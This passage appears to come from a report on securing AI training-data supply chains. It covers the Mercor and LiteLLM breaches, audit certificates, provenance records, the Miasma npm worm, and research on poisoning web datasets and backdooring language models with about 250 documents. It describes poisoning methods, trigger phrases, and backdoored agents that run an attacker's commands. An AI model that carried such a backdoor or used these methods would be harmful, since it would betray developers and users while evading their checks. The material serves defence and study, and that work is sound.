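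Mercor, a three-year-old company valued at $10 billion in its last funding round, specializes in training data written by experts. Its contractors include engineers, lawyers, doctors, bankers and journalists, and its clients have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (The Next Web, 2026). According to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach Puts AI Industry* (2026), Mercor is one of only a few firms that the leading labs rely on for such data. Vetting a few vendors would therefore cover much of the expert-written data, but an intruder at one of them could reach several competing developers.

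### The Mercor breach

The attack began with LiteLLM, a free software package that connects other programs to AI services. On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the public site where programmers get Python software. FutureSearch (2026), an AI company, was the first to report the malware to PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the versions were available for about 40 minutes. The malware searched each computer it was installed on for database passwords, cloud account keys and similar credentials, and sent what it found to the attackers.

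LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a tool it used to scan its software for security problems. To find the weak point, a developer vetting Mercor would therefore have had to check LiteLLM and then Trivy as well. The attack affected more than 2,500 organizations, according to an AI-generated summary in an incident database, OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026).

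In *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that Mercor had confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" hit. Mercor said it had moved promptly to contain the incident and that outside investigators were at work. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records, and published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about these claims, and it was unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained the data.

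Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. According to Benzinga, OpenAI continued its projects but was investigating whether the breach had affected its proprietary datasets. OpenAI said the breach did not affect its users' data. The main concern raised publicly was that competitors might learn how the labs train their models.

HR Dive found at least four proposed class actions by contractors in federal court in Northern California, accusing Mercor of negligence and breach of privacy, among other things. One complaint alleges that the breach affected more than 40,000 people, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. Bindley (2026), in *USA*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that there were at least seven suits by late April. The plaintiffs say the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers'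 computers. Mercor said it strongly disputed the "speculative claims" in the suits.

Plaintiffs also allege that Mercor trained clients' models on materials that other companies may own. If a contractor pasted in code from a former employer, a buyer relying on Mercor's records could mistake the contractor for the code's author, even if the records correctly showed who submitted it.

### Reading and writing

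None of these accounts reports that anyone altered training data. That is weak evidence that nobody did, because whether the attackers could have altered data depends on which credentials they obtained.

A stolen password lets a thief do whatever its owner could do. An analyst's database account might be able to look up examples but not change them, so a thief with that password could copy the whole database but not edit it. A thief with an administrator's password could do both. The LiteLLM malware collected whatever credentials it found, so it could have taken both kinds.

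Theft is also easier to notice than poisoning. Fifty planted examples would total about 100 kilobytes if each were 2,000 characters long, and four terabytes is 40 million times as much. Extortionists then announce what they took in order to get paid. An intruder who wanted to poison a dataset, perhaps using credentials bought from the thieves, would make a small change and keep quiet.

Even read-only access to a vendor's files would help an intruder with a later attack, because the vendor's instructions and reviewers' comments show what an acceptable example looks like and which mistakes reviewers tend to catch. If these documents are stolen, the developer should assume that future attackers know the checks and should change those checks.

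Mercor could check its finished datasets for tampering by comparing them with copies or hashes stored elsewhere before March 24. Datasets still in progress that day would have no finished copy to compare, so Mercor would need a reliable record of every edit.

### What the certificates covered

Before the attack, LiteLLM's website advertised two security credentials, SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, according to TechInformed. Corporate buyers often ask for one or both before signing a contract.

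In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls. The auditor always examines security, and the company can add other subjects, such as privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a certain date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months, for instance by choosing 25 former employees and checking that the company closed their accounts. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certifier checks that the company identifies its risks, chooses measures against them and reviews those measures regularly.

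Neither involves testing a dataset for poison. The closest they come is an optional part of SOC 2, processing integrity, which covers whether a system handles data completely, accurately and with proper authorization. If a freelancer submitted a planted Larkfield example through his own account and his reviewer approved it, the example would have gone through the authorized process. The company being audited also helps decide which systems the audit covers, so a buyer should check that it covers the system where contractors write and edit examples.

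LiteLLM's certifications soon came into question. According to DigitalToday, TechCrunch reported that LiteLLM had twice obtained certification with the help of Delve, a company that automates the paperwork. Days before the malware appeared, an anonymous writer, DeepDelver (2026), had accused the company in *Delve* of faking evidence and of writing conclusions for auditors who approved them without real checks.

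Delve denied this in *Response to Misleading Claims*, saying that it does not issue reports, that independent licensed auditors test the controls and write the final opinions, and that its prefilled documents are only templates. Its chief executive, Kaushik, later apologized to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, writing that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He offered free repeat audits, removed some audit firms from Delve's network and stopped automation that interacted with audits. He also said the accuser was a malicious attacker who had bought Delve's service under false pretenses and stolen its data, and that the posts mixed fabrications with material taken out of context.

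Delve's changes suggest that at least some of its audit arrangements needed repair, but they don't prove the accusation of fraud or show that LiteLLM's own reports were unsound. The accountant Blake Oliver, who said he had not verified the allegations, argued in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that companies had anyway turned SOC 2 into "a checkbox exercise". The company being audited usually pays for the audit, as with factory audits.

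LiteLLM left Delve for a competitor, Vanta, and said it would choose an independent auditor itself. It announced a new SOC 2 Type 2 report on September 8. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that its own release system "built, signed and published" another malicious version on October 21.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traced the October attack to a master key that somebody committed to a public code repository in May. The key led to the theft of three tokens, which work like temporary passwords, for accounts on the code-hosting site GitHub. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the hackers used stolen tokens to submit and approve the malicious code.

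The October attack better illustrates the risks that remain after certification, because no one has publicly accused the September audit of being unsound. Auditors test a sample of controls over a past period, and one leaked key can defeat controls that worked throughout that period. In November LiteLLM announced that Trail of Bits, a firm that looks for weaknesses in software, had helped to harden its product. That work is closer to what the Bangladesh Accord's engineers did than to a general audit.

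A buyer could have learned more about the March attack by asking specifically whether Mercor fixed the exact version of each outside package it installed. LiteLLM said its official packaged version, which fixes those versions, was unaffected. Companies whose computers automatically fetched the newest release were exposed during those 40 minutes.

### Scale AI's open documents

Scale AI is an older and larger competitor of Mercor. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale had been running projects for Meta, Google and xAI partly through Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. The reporters viewed thousands of pages in 85 documents, some of them marked confidential. Some files listed contractors' private email addresses and whether managers suspected them of cheating. The reporters found no sign that an intruder had used the documents, and Scale said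 it was investigating and had disabled public sharing.

If the editable files included project instructions, the exposure was more serious than a leak, because an outsider could have changed the instructions and led honest contractors to write unsafe code. Every contractor would have passed an identity check, and their answers would have agreed because they were all following the same bad advice. Buyers tend to ask who can edit the finished examples, but they should also ask who can edit the instructions.

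Inc. magazine reported the same month on internal documents from a Scale project for Google in 2023 and 2024. The project was supposed to employ experts, but some contributors submitted gibberish, wrong answers and text copied from a chatbot. Scale disputed the story and said it had safeguards that removed such work before delivery.

A vendor can catch many people who submit junk to get paid for little effort by mixing in questions whose answers it already knows. A poisoner would answer those questions correctly and do good work on nearly everything else, so Scale's safeguards could have worked as described and still missed the poisoner. But the episode suggests that getting onto an expert project was easier than a customer would have assumed.

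### Who is doing the work

Contractors on these projects work remotely, and the person who passes the interview may not be the one who later does the work. An approved contractor might rent or sell their account to someone else. Governments exploit the same weakness. In June 2025 the US Justice Department said that North Koreans with stolen or fake identities had obtained remote technology jobs at more than 100 American companies. They were mostly after wages, but some stole data. The same method would be easy to try at a data vendor that recruits thousands of programmers online.

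Vendors can respond with video interviews, face scans and software that watches contractors' screens. But these checks collect the kind of information that plaintiffs suing Mercor say the breach exposed. Recordings of a contractor's face and voice might also help an impostor pass another vendor's checks. A vendor could reduce these risks by deleting the recordings once it has confirmed the contractor's identity and keeping only the result.

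Subcontracting makes workers' identities harder to establish. Suppose the vendor is short of programmers and passes 30,000 of the 100,000 examples to a staffing company in another country, which gives 10,000 of them to a smaller firm. The smaller firm hires programmers to write the code, and each company can assume that another checked the programmers' passports. The developer's list of sources may name only the staffing company, just as RINA's certificate for Ali Enterprises put RINA's name on a local subcontractor's work.

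Contractors may also know a project only by a code name. A contractor who noticed something odd about requests that mention Larkfield could tell a supervisor, but would not know which developer to warn. A buyer could require the vendor to give every contractor, including those at subcontractors, a confidential address for reporting such concerns directly to the buyer's staff.

### What a buyer could check

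A developer can ask for evidence that relates more directly to the data than a security certificate does. The table lists four such checks and the attackers they would stop or expose.

| Check | Evidence the buyer requests | Attacker it would stop or expose | Attacker who could get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access controls | Every account that can change examples or instructions, with the reason it needs to | An intruder with an ordinary contractor's password; a freelancer who left months ago | An intruder with an administrator's key |
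| Worker identity | Proof that the person who passed the interview is still the one working | Someone using a rented or stolen account | A qualified programmer who works for an intelligence service under his own name |
| Edit logs | Each change, with its time and author, in a store the vendor cannot alter | An employee or intruder who changes other people's work | A freelancer who writes the planted example himself |
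| Duplicate labeling | Ratings of the same item by several people who cannot see one another's answers | One dishonest rater | A group of raters working together |

Requiring a second person to approve every edit would strengthen the access controls, but the October attack on LiteLLM shows how an intruder can supply both the edit and the approval. The vendor could make this harder by requiring the approver to use a physical security key, which an intruder can't copy from a computer.

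Duplicate labeling depends heavily on the identity check. Suppose a vendor has 100 raters, randomly assigns three to each of 100,000 comparisons and accepts the majority's choice. One dishonest rater can never win a vote alone. But if one person secretly controls five of the 100 accounts, at least two of them will be assigned to the same comparison about 0.6 percent of the time, which lets that person decide roughly 590 results. With 20 accounts, the share rises to about 10 percent. The attacker cannot choose which comparisons these are, and many would be useless for a particular backdoor.

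The method also takes three times as much labor and suits ratings better than written work. Three programmers given the same request will write three different programs, which may all be sound, so there is no majority answer.

If the vendor ran all four checks itself, a dishonest owner could defeat them, for instance by inventing contractors. The developer could make that harder by interviewing some contractors directly, but the owner could still hire an accomplice to write the examples.

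## Miasma and web datasets: what provenance records prove

A developer that has vetted its vendor still needs to know that the files it trains on are the ones the vendor made. Digital provenance records can establish that, and they make it much easier to remove a bad source later. They can't show that the original files were clean, and most web data has no vendor to start the record.

### A chain of three files

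The records combine hashes with digital signatures. To sign files, a vendor creates a pair of linked keys, which are very long numbers, then keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software uses the private key and a file's hash to produce a signature, which anyone can check with the public key. Without the private key, an intruder has no practical way to forge a valid signature. An attestation is a signed statement about how a file was produced, such as which program made it and from what input.

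Suppose the developer of the coding assistant keeps records for three files. The hashes in the table are invented and shortened. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64-character hashes.

| File | Hash | Made from | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the vendor's 100,000 examples | 7c1e | The contractors' submissions | The vendor |
| B: the 96,000 examples left after removing duplicates | e20b | File 7c1e, using cleaning program 51fa | The developer's data team |
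| C: the finished assistant | 09d4 | File e20b, using training program 8b36 | The developer's training team |

The records for B and C each include the hash of the previous file, so an investigator can trace the finished model back to the vendor. The developer keeps the records in a log that nobody can rewrite, as the NSA guidance recommends.

If an intruder adds 50 Larkfield examples to file A after the vendor signs it, the file's hash will no longer be 7c1e. The intruder can compute the new hash but can't sign it as the vendor. An employee who adds the examples to file B may have the authority to sign a new record for it, but a colleague can rerun the cleaning program on file A, get a different file and ask where the extra examples came from. If someone swaps the finished assistant for another model, its hash won't match 09d4.

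The chain won't expose planted examples that a freelancer wrote before the vendor signed file A, because every hash and signature will match. An intruder who steals the vendor's private key can also sign a poisoned file. If someone alters the cleaning program to insert the examples, the record will correctly identify the altered program, but that helps only if someone compares it with the approved version.

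The link between files B and C is the weakest. An engineer could train the assistant on file B plus 50 extra examples and sign a record that lists only file B. Colleagues could not easily catch this by repeating the training, because large training runs rarely produce exactly the same numbers twice.

One hash for a whole file also doesn't show which example changed. The vendor can fix this by building a hash tree: it hashes each example separately, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. If one of the 100,000 examples later changes, the developer can find it by following the mismatched hashes down about 17 levels of the tree.

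### The Miasma worm

Many programmers build software from free packages on npm, a public site for JavaScript code. Some packages carry an attestation that follows SLSA, a set of security standards for producing software. In SLSA's analogy, the attestation is like a factory stamp that shows which system built the package.

On June 1, 2026, attackers published malicious versions of at least 32 npm packages from the software company Red Hat. The packages together average about 80,000 downloads a week, according to Wiz's *Miasma* (2026). The malware, Miasma, ran when a programmer installed an affected version. It stole passwords and keys and used them to infect more packages.

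First-hand analyses confirm that the malicious versions had valid SLSA attestations. Microsoft (2026) found "authentic provenance signatures" on them, and Wiz described the attestations as valid. In *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, the security researcher Proulx (2026) traced one version to its entry in a public log and reported that the signatures verified. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) attributes the attack to a compromised GitHub account but does not discuss the attestations.

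Red Hat published these packages through an automated system on GitHub. Changes to the main branch, the official copy of the code, required a review, but the attackers never touched that branch. They used an employee's account to create temporary branches containing their own publishing program, and deleted the branches within about a minute. GitHub issued that program a short-lived token as proof of identity. According to Proulx, npm checked that the token listed the right organization, repository and program filename, but did not check the branch. He inferred this from what npm accepted, without seeing Red Hat's settings.

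The attestation accurately recorded the temporary branch, so a customer who compared it with Red Hat's usual branch could have spotted the problem. But customers typically check only that a package has a valid attestation from the expected repository. A signature shows which process produced a file, but the file can still be harmful. Proulx compares relying on this check to trusting the padlock in a web browser, which shows that the connection is encrypted, not that the site is safe.

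Microsoft also writes that the worm spread further with "forged" attestations. The malware obtained them through Sigstore, the service that signs npm's genuine attestations, so "forged" probably refers to how the attackers got the signatures, not to signatures that fail verification.

### Stronger attestations

Three weeks earlier, attackers had used similar malware against TanStack, a popular family of npm packages. The worm spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. These malicious packages also had valid attestations, and several reports said they met SLSA's Build Level 3.

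SLSA (2026) disputed that label. npm's built-in system meets only Level 2, which ties a package to its source code and the system that built it. Level 3 also requires the system to isolate each build so that it can't interfere with other builds or reach the signing keys. The TanStack attackers had planted code in storage that a later, legitimate build used. SLSA argues that a Level 3 system would have prevented this.

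Level 3 would probably not have stopped Miasma, because the attackers had permission to start their own build and so did not need to interfere with a legitimate one. SLSA cautions that isolation does not ensure that the source code or build instructions are "well-intentioned".

Simpler controls would have helped more. Red Hat could have allowed publishing only from a protected branch, and npm now lets maintainers hold each release until a person approves it with a second login step. Proulx notes that both are optional and expects few maintainers to turn on the approval step.

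According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, the worm also began adding files to code repositories, and these files ran when a programmer opened the project in an editor or an AI coding tool. Opening an infected project did not involve installing an npm package, so there was no package attestation to check. On June 5, GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories in 105 seconds. NSFOCUS blames a group called TeamPCP, but Wiz points out that the group had already released its malware publicly, so someone else could have used it.

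CybelAngel's *Miasma Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says the stolen login details had been in criminals' records for nearly seven weeks before the attack. Proulx also suspects that malware took them from an employee's computer, though he had not confirmed it. If CybelAngel is right, a search for leaked passwords could have given Red Hat time to replace them. A developer could ask its data vendors to run such searches regularly.

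### The same attack on a data vendor

A data vendor could suffer a similar attack. Suppose an intruder steals a project manager's password, creates a temporary project, number 417, adds 50 Larkfield examples and exports them in the next delivery. The vendor's software signs an attestation that accurately says the examples came from its export system and from project 417. If the developer's software checks only the signature, it accepts the delivery.

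The developer could instead accept examples only from a list of approved projects. The intruder would then have to put the examples in one of those projects, where other people might see them.

This check requires the vendor and the developer to agree in advance on what a normal record looks like. Otherwise the developer may collect thousands of attestations that nobody reads.

### Buying expired domains

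Web pages usually have no supplier who will vouch for them in writing. Someone who compiles a list of pages can record what they contained at the time, but usually didn't write them and may not know who did.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines ten image datasets that are lists of web addresses. Someone who buys expired domains on these lists can replace the pictures at those addresses. The researchers calculated that $60 would buy control of at least 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a widely used dataset, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images.

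To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each list and recorded the requests. They served no poisoned images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The researchers then tested the effect on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset, made the trained model mislabel a chosen picture in 60 percent of trials. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as obscene worked more than 90 percent of the time.

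The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already used the method. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed owners and now served different images, but found no malicious ones. The closest match belonged to a company that had bought the domain to show advertisements.

Published hashes would have exposed such a change. If the list includes each image's hash, the developer's software can discard any download that doesn't match. After the researchers contacted the datasets' maintainers, six of the ten datasets added hashes, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

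Checking images against their original hashes also discards many harmless ones, because resizing or recompressing a picture changes its hash. When the researchers compared a 2018 copy of one dataset with the images at the same addresses in 2023, 2.9 million of its 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded about 62 percent of the images still available. A perceptual hash, which stays the same after small visual changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it.

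Even a strict hash check protects an image only against changes made after the hash is computed. One dataset took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release, 0.1 percent of its images were already on expired domains that anyone could have bought for less than $1,000 in total.

### Wikipedia snapshots

Hashes protect even less against a second attack that Carlini and colleagues examined. Wikipedia's volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but developers usually train on a saved snapshot of the site. An attacker who edits an article just before Wikipedia saves it can get the edit into the snapshot, even if a volunteer reverts the live page an hour later.

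The researchers studied the timing of past snapshots and edits without changing any articles. They estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia and into a median of 8.2 percent across other languages. They did not account for Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing or its ability to block users, so a real attacker would manage less.

The snapshot's hash would still be correct, because the file would be exactly what Wikipedia published. Wikipedia could provide more protection than the hash does by holding each snapshot for a day and applying corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. The researchers estimate that this would catch about 90 percent of the edits that volunteers eventually reverse, compared with 50 percent after five minutes.

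### Comments and protest tools

Wikipedia and image lists are small parts of the web. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker could get text into training data by posting comments on ordinary pages. They used saved pages from Common Crawl and posted nothing on live sites.

They found comment sections on 3.4 percent of about 182,000 sampled pages. When they replaced real comments with planted text, 71.9 percent of it remained after software had reduced the page to plain text. Only 5.5 percent of those pages then passed the filters that developers use to remove junk. Multiplying the three figures gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

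0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent.

That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, a large public training dataset. At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 planted documents into the final dataset. The estimate treats every page with a comment section as open to the attacker, so moderators and login requirements would raise the number of pages.

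The researchers trained small models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on text that favored one company over a competitor. The planted text shifted the models' preferences, but later fine-tuning on clean data removed much of the shift. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of it, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15 percent. These results concern a general bias, and a backdoor with a rare trigger might behave differently.

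A planted comment also makes the source record misleading. If the comment appears under an article on a respected newspaper's site, the developer's records will list the newspaper's address, even though a stranger wrote the comment. To avoid this, the developer would have to record which part of the page each passage came from, or drop comments altogether.

Carlini and colleagues found no sign of real attacks on web datasets, but later research found evidence of deliberate contamination. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of three tools that opponents of AI run on their own websites. Two of the tools trap crawlers in endless generated pages, and the third feeds them text and code with deliberate errors. The researchers found 564 distinct documents from these tools in Common Crawl and one document in FineWeb, a training dataset that developers can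 download.

In a separate test, a public filter for code accepted 93.6 percent of the samples from the tool that inserts errors, close to its 95 percent rate for real code. Two-thirds of those samples contained mistakes.

564 documents are unlikely to do much harm in a web archive with billions of pages, and the tools' operators want to waste developers' resources or worsen their models, not plant backdoors. But Zhang and colleagues could trace these documents only because people had publicly posted the websites' addresses, which a covert attacker would not do. The most prominent claim of a targeted attack is still the doubtful one about Pliny and DeepSeek.

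### The 2025 security guidance

The NSA guidance, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) co-wrote, adopts most of the defenses that Carlini and colleagues proposed. Under this guidance, people who compile datasets should publish a hash for every item and regularly check the sites for changes. Developers should check the hashes as they download and discard any item whose hash doesn't match.

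Under the guidance, software also checks the certificate of the developer's database of signed data before each training run. If the check fails, the developer should stop the run and audit the entire database.

These steps would catch an intruder or employee who altered file A or B, but not data that was bad on arrival.

The guidance also asks compilers of web datasets to certify, to the best of their ability, that the data contained nothing malicious when they published it. If a dataset has a billion pages, its compiler can realistically vouch for the hashes but can't have read all the pages.

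### AI bills of materials

An ordinary AI bill of materials relies on the supplier's word. Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025), in *TAIBOM*, propose a stricter version that includes signed hashes of the training data, code, settings and finished model, linked in a chain like the one above. They also released software to produce these records.

The TAIBOM paper compares its format with model cards, the descriptions that developers often publish with a model, and with SPDX and CycloneDX, two established formats for listing software components. Model cards contain whatever the developer chooses to report. SPDX and CycloneDX can include a dataset's hash but don't link that dataset to the model trained on it. TAIBOM makes this link, so a developer that learns of a problem in one dataset can look up the affected models.

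Safronov and colleagues list poisoning detection among its uses, but it detects only changes made to a dataset after someone has signed it. They acknowledge that "trusted" does not necessarily mean "secure".

They also do not specify how detailed the records should be. A single entry for the vendor's 100,000 examples would not let the developer trace one freelancer's work.

### Proof that a model used the recorded data

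TAIBOM's signatures still depend on someone honestly reporting which data went into the training run. A zero-knowledge proof could remove some of that dependence. Such a proof lets one party convince another that a calculation was correct without revealing the private information used in it.

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, built such a system for fine-tuning. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the dataset that fixes its contents without revealing them. For each training step, software then produces a proof that the developer used examples from that dataset and updated the model by the declared method. The system combines these into one final proof, which a customer such as Larkfield could check without seeing the training data.

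Producing the proof took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per training step. A run of 3,000 steps would need about 14 to 26 hours of extra computing if the software handled the steps one at a time. Checking the final proof took less than a fifth of a second. The models also predicted text 2 to 3 percent worse on a standard measure, partly because the system replaces some calculations with approximations that are easier to prove.

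The system covers only a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added numbers, called an adapter. Pre-training changes every number in the model over a vastly larger amount of text, so these figures are weak evidence of whether a similar proof would be practical for it. The proof also starts from a public model and doesn't cover how that model was made, so it would still be valid if the model had a backdoor.

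Specialized chips offer an alternative that takes less computation. They can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement about which program ran. Akgül and colleagues argue that such a statement alone can't settle a dispute about which data the developer used, and suggest combining these chips with proofs.

A proof of training would be most useful against an insider at the developer, because an engineer could no longer secretly add 50 examples without recording them. It would not protect against examples already in the committed dataset.

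### Tracing a bad source after discovery

Provenance records are much more useful once someone has found a problem. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend keeping them partly because a reliable log helps identify where malicious data came from.

Suppose the vendor tells the developer in June that an intruder controlled one contractor's account from March 3 to March 9. The vendor's log shows that the account submitted or edited 1,200 examples that week. The developer traces those examples to file B, which its records show it used to fine-tune two of its six current models. If repairing each model costs $3 million, the developer spends $6 million. Without the records, it might have to repair all six for $18 million.

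Records can also help with web data. If the developer kept the address and download date of every page, it can delete everything it downloaded from a domain after the domain changed owners. It can also delete pages from sites that serve deliberate errors when researchers publish those sites' addresses.

Investigators used provenance this way after Miasma. npm deleted the malicious versions, but the public log of attestations is permanent, so Proulx could still match a deleted package to the temporary branch that produced it. Programmers could check their own installation records against the published list of bad versions.

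Hashes were less helpful for finding other copies of the malware. Wiz found that Miasma encrypted itself differently for each infection, so each copy had a different hash. A developer that searches its data for the hash of a known planted example will likewise find only exact duplicates. Searching by source is more reliable because it also finds examples that look nothing like the known one.

But the developer doesn't know what to trace until someone reports a problem. With Miasma, that happened within hours. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, the main file grew about twentyfold, from roughly 200 kilobytes to 4.29 megabytes, and it ran as soon as anyone installed it. The 50 planted examples, by contrast, would barely change the size of the training data, and the backdoor would stay dormant.

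## The 250-document experiment: how little poison is needed

Researchers used to measure data poisoning as a share of the training data, often 0.1 percent. At that share, an attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens to backdoor a model trained on 260 billion, and larger models would be harder to attack. In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share. About 250 documents were enough in its experiments, whether the model trained on 6 billion tokens or 260 billion.

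### Seventy-two models

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice that much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times.

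The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers chose this harmless behavior because they could measure it during pre-training, whereas a tendency to write unsafe code shows up reliably only after fine-tuning has taught the model to write code on request.

To test each model, the researchers had it continue 300 passages, with and without the trigger. They measured the perplexity of its output, or how hard each token is to predict. Random text has a much higher perplexity than ordinary prose, and a rise of 50 was already a sign of noticeably damaged writing. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training.

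The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035 percent of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, yet the largest model was no harder to backdoor. In Anthropic's charts, the smallest model showed the weakest effect with 250 documents, and the curves for all four sizes largely overlapped with 500. A possible explanation is that larger models train on more clean text but also learn more from each example, which roughly cancels out the dilution.

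The team also tested a second behavior, switching from English to German, by further training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1 and 5 percent. Again, the number of poisoned examples the model had seen predicted success much better than the share did.

### Small numbers in fine-tuning data

The same pattern held for fine-tuning, which matters more to a company buying 100,000 coding examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

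They also taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples produced a success rate above 80 percent in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The researchers fitted a formula to these results, in which *n* is the size of the dataset and *b* the number of poisoned examples:

success rate ≈ (2/*n*)^(0.9^*b*)

By this formula, an attacker facing a dataset 100 times larger needs only about five more poisoned examples to keep the same success rate. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the data about as well, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact number.

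The 50 planted Larkfield examples are therefore plausibly enough for an attack. But writing subtly unsafe code for one customer is more complicated than switching languages, and the experiment doesn't show how many examples a model would need to learn it.

### Training on clean data afterwards

Further clean training weakened the backdoors. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the German responses slowly became less frequent over at least 1,700 more training steps. When the researchers put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterward reduced the attack's success to almost nothing.

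The researchers also simulated safety training by showing the backdoored models German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate below 30 percent. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the rate fell almost to zero.

These examples corrected the specific behavior the researchers had planted. Ordinary safety training might do something similar for a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because developers already train their models to refuse those. They have no comparable reason to write corrective examples about Larkfield. In the Sleeper Agents experiments, other backdoors survived safety training.

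### Harder behaviors and larger models

The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, and the leading models are much larger. Banerjee and Aarne nevertheless take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison language models "of any size". Anthropic, however, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise notes that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data.

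The closest follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), tested a more dangerous behavior in smaller models. The backdoor made an AI agent download and run an attacker's program. The researchers, two of whom had also worked on the 250-document study, trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer.

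The researchers poisoned 0.1 percent of the pre-training data and kept later training clean. On 92.7 percent of test prompts, the largest model ran the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. The trigger was a company's name in a file path, which could appear in the customer's own request, as Larkfield's name could. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

A much smaller dose had far less effect. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the largest model ran the command on only 1.4 percent of prompts, again counting any success in 32 attempts. The rate was 20 percent at the 0.1 percent dose with the same trigger and random seed. The smaller dose contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. This suggests that harder behaviors need more poison, but the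 comparison is imperfect because the 1.4 percent comes from a single run and the researchers measured it after several further stages of training.

Hu and colleagues also found that larger models were more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1 percent in the smallest model to 51.9 and 92.7 percent in the two larger ones. But all three models trained on the same amount of data with the same share of poison, so the experiment doesn't test whether a fixed number of poisoned documents keeps working as the dataset grows. The evidence on model size is also mixed. When Graf and colleagues planted a general preference for one company, larger models lost more of that preference in later fine-tuning.

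That kind of bias also increased more gradually with the amount of poison. In the smallest model that Graf and colleagues trained, poisoning 0.1 percent of the tokens raised the model's preference for the favored company by 18.6 percentage points before fine-tuning, while poisoning 0.001 percent raised it by 3 points. An attacker who wants to shift a model's opinions may therefore need much more text than one who wants to plant a hidden response to a rare phrase.

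The share of poisoned data also affects a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pre-training data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share. They tested only larger shares than backdoors use, but if the pattern holds at those tiny shares, 250 documents would do too little general damage to show up in a quality test.

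A buyer also can't rely on clean data to dilute the poison. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that adding clean examples to poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen a backdoor. In 15 runs that mixed 500 poisoned examples with 100,000 clean ones, the planted behavior never appeared on the control prompts, so a tester without the trigger would have missed it. The effect depended on the kind of clean data, and general instruction data on its own produced no backdoor.

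### Purchased demonstrations for agents

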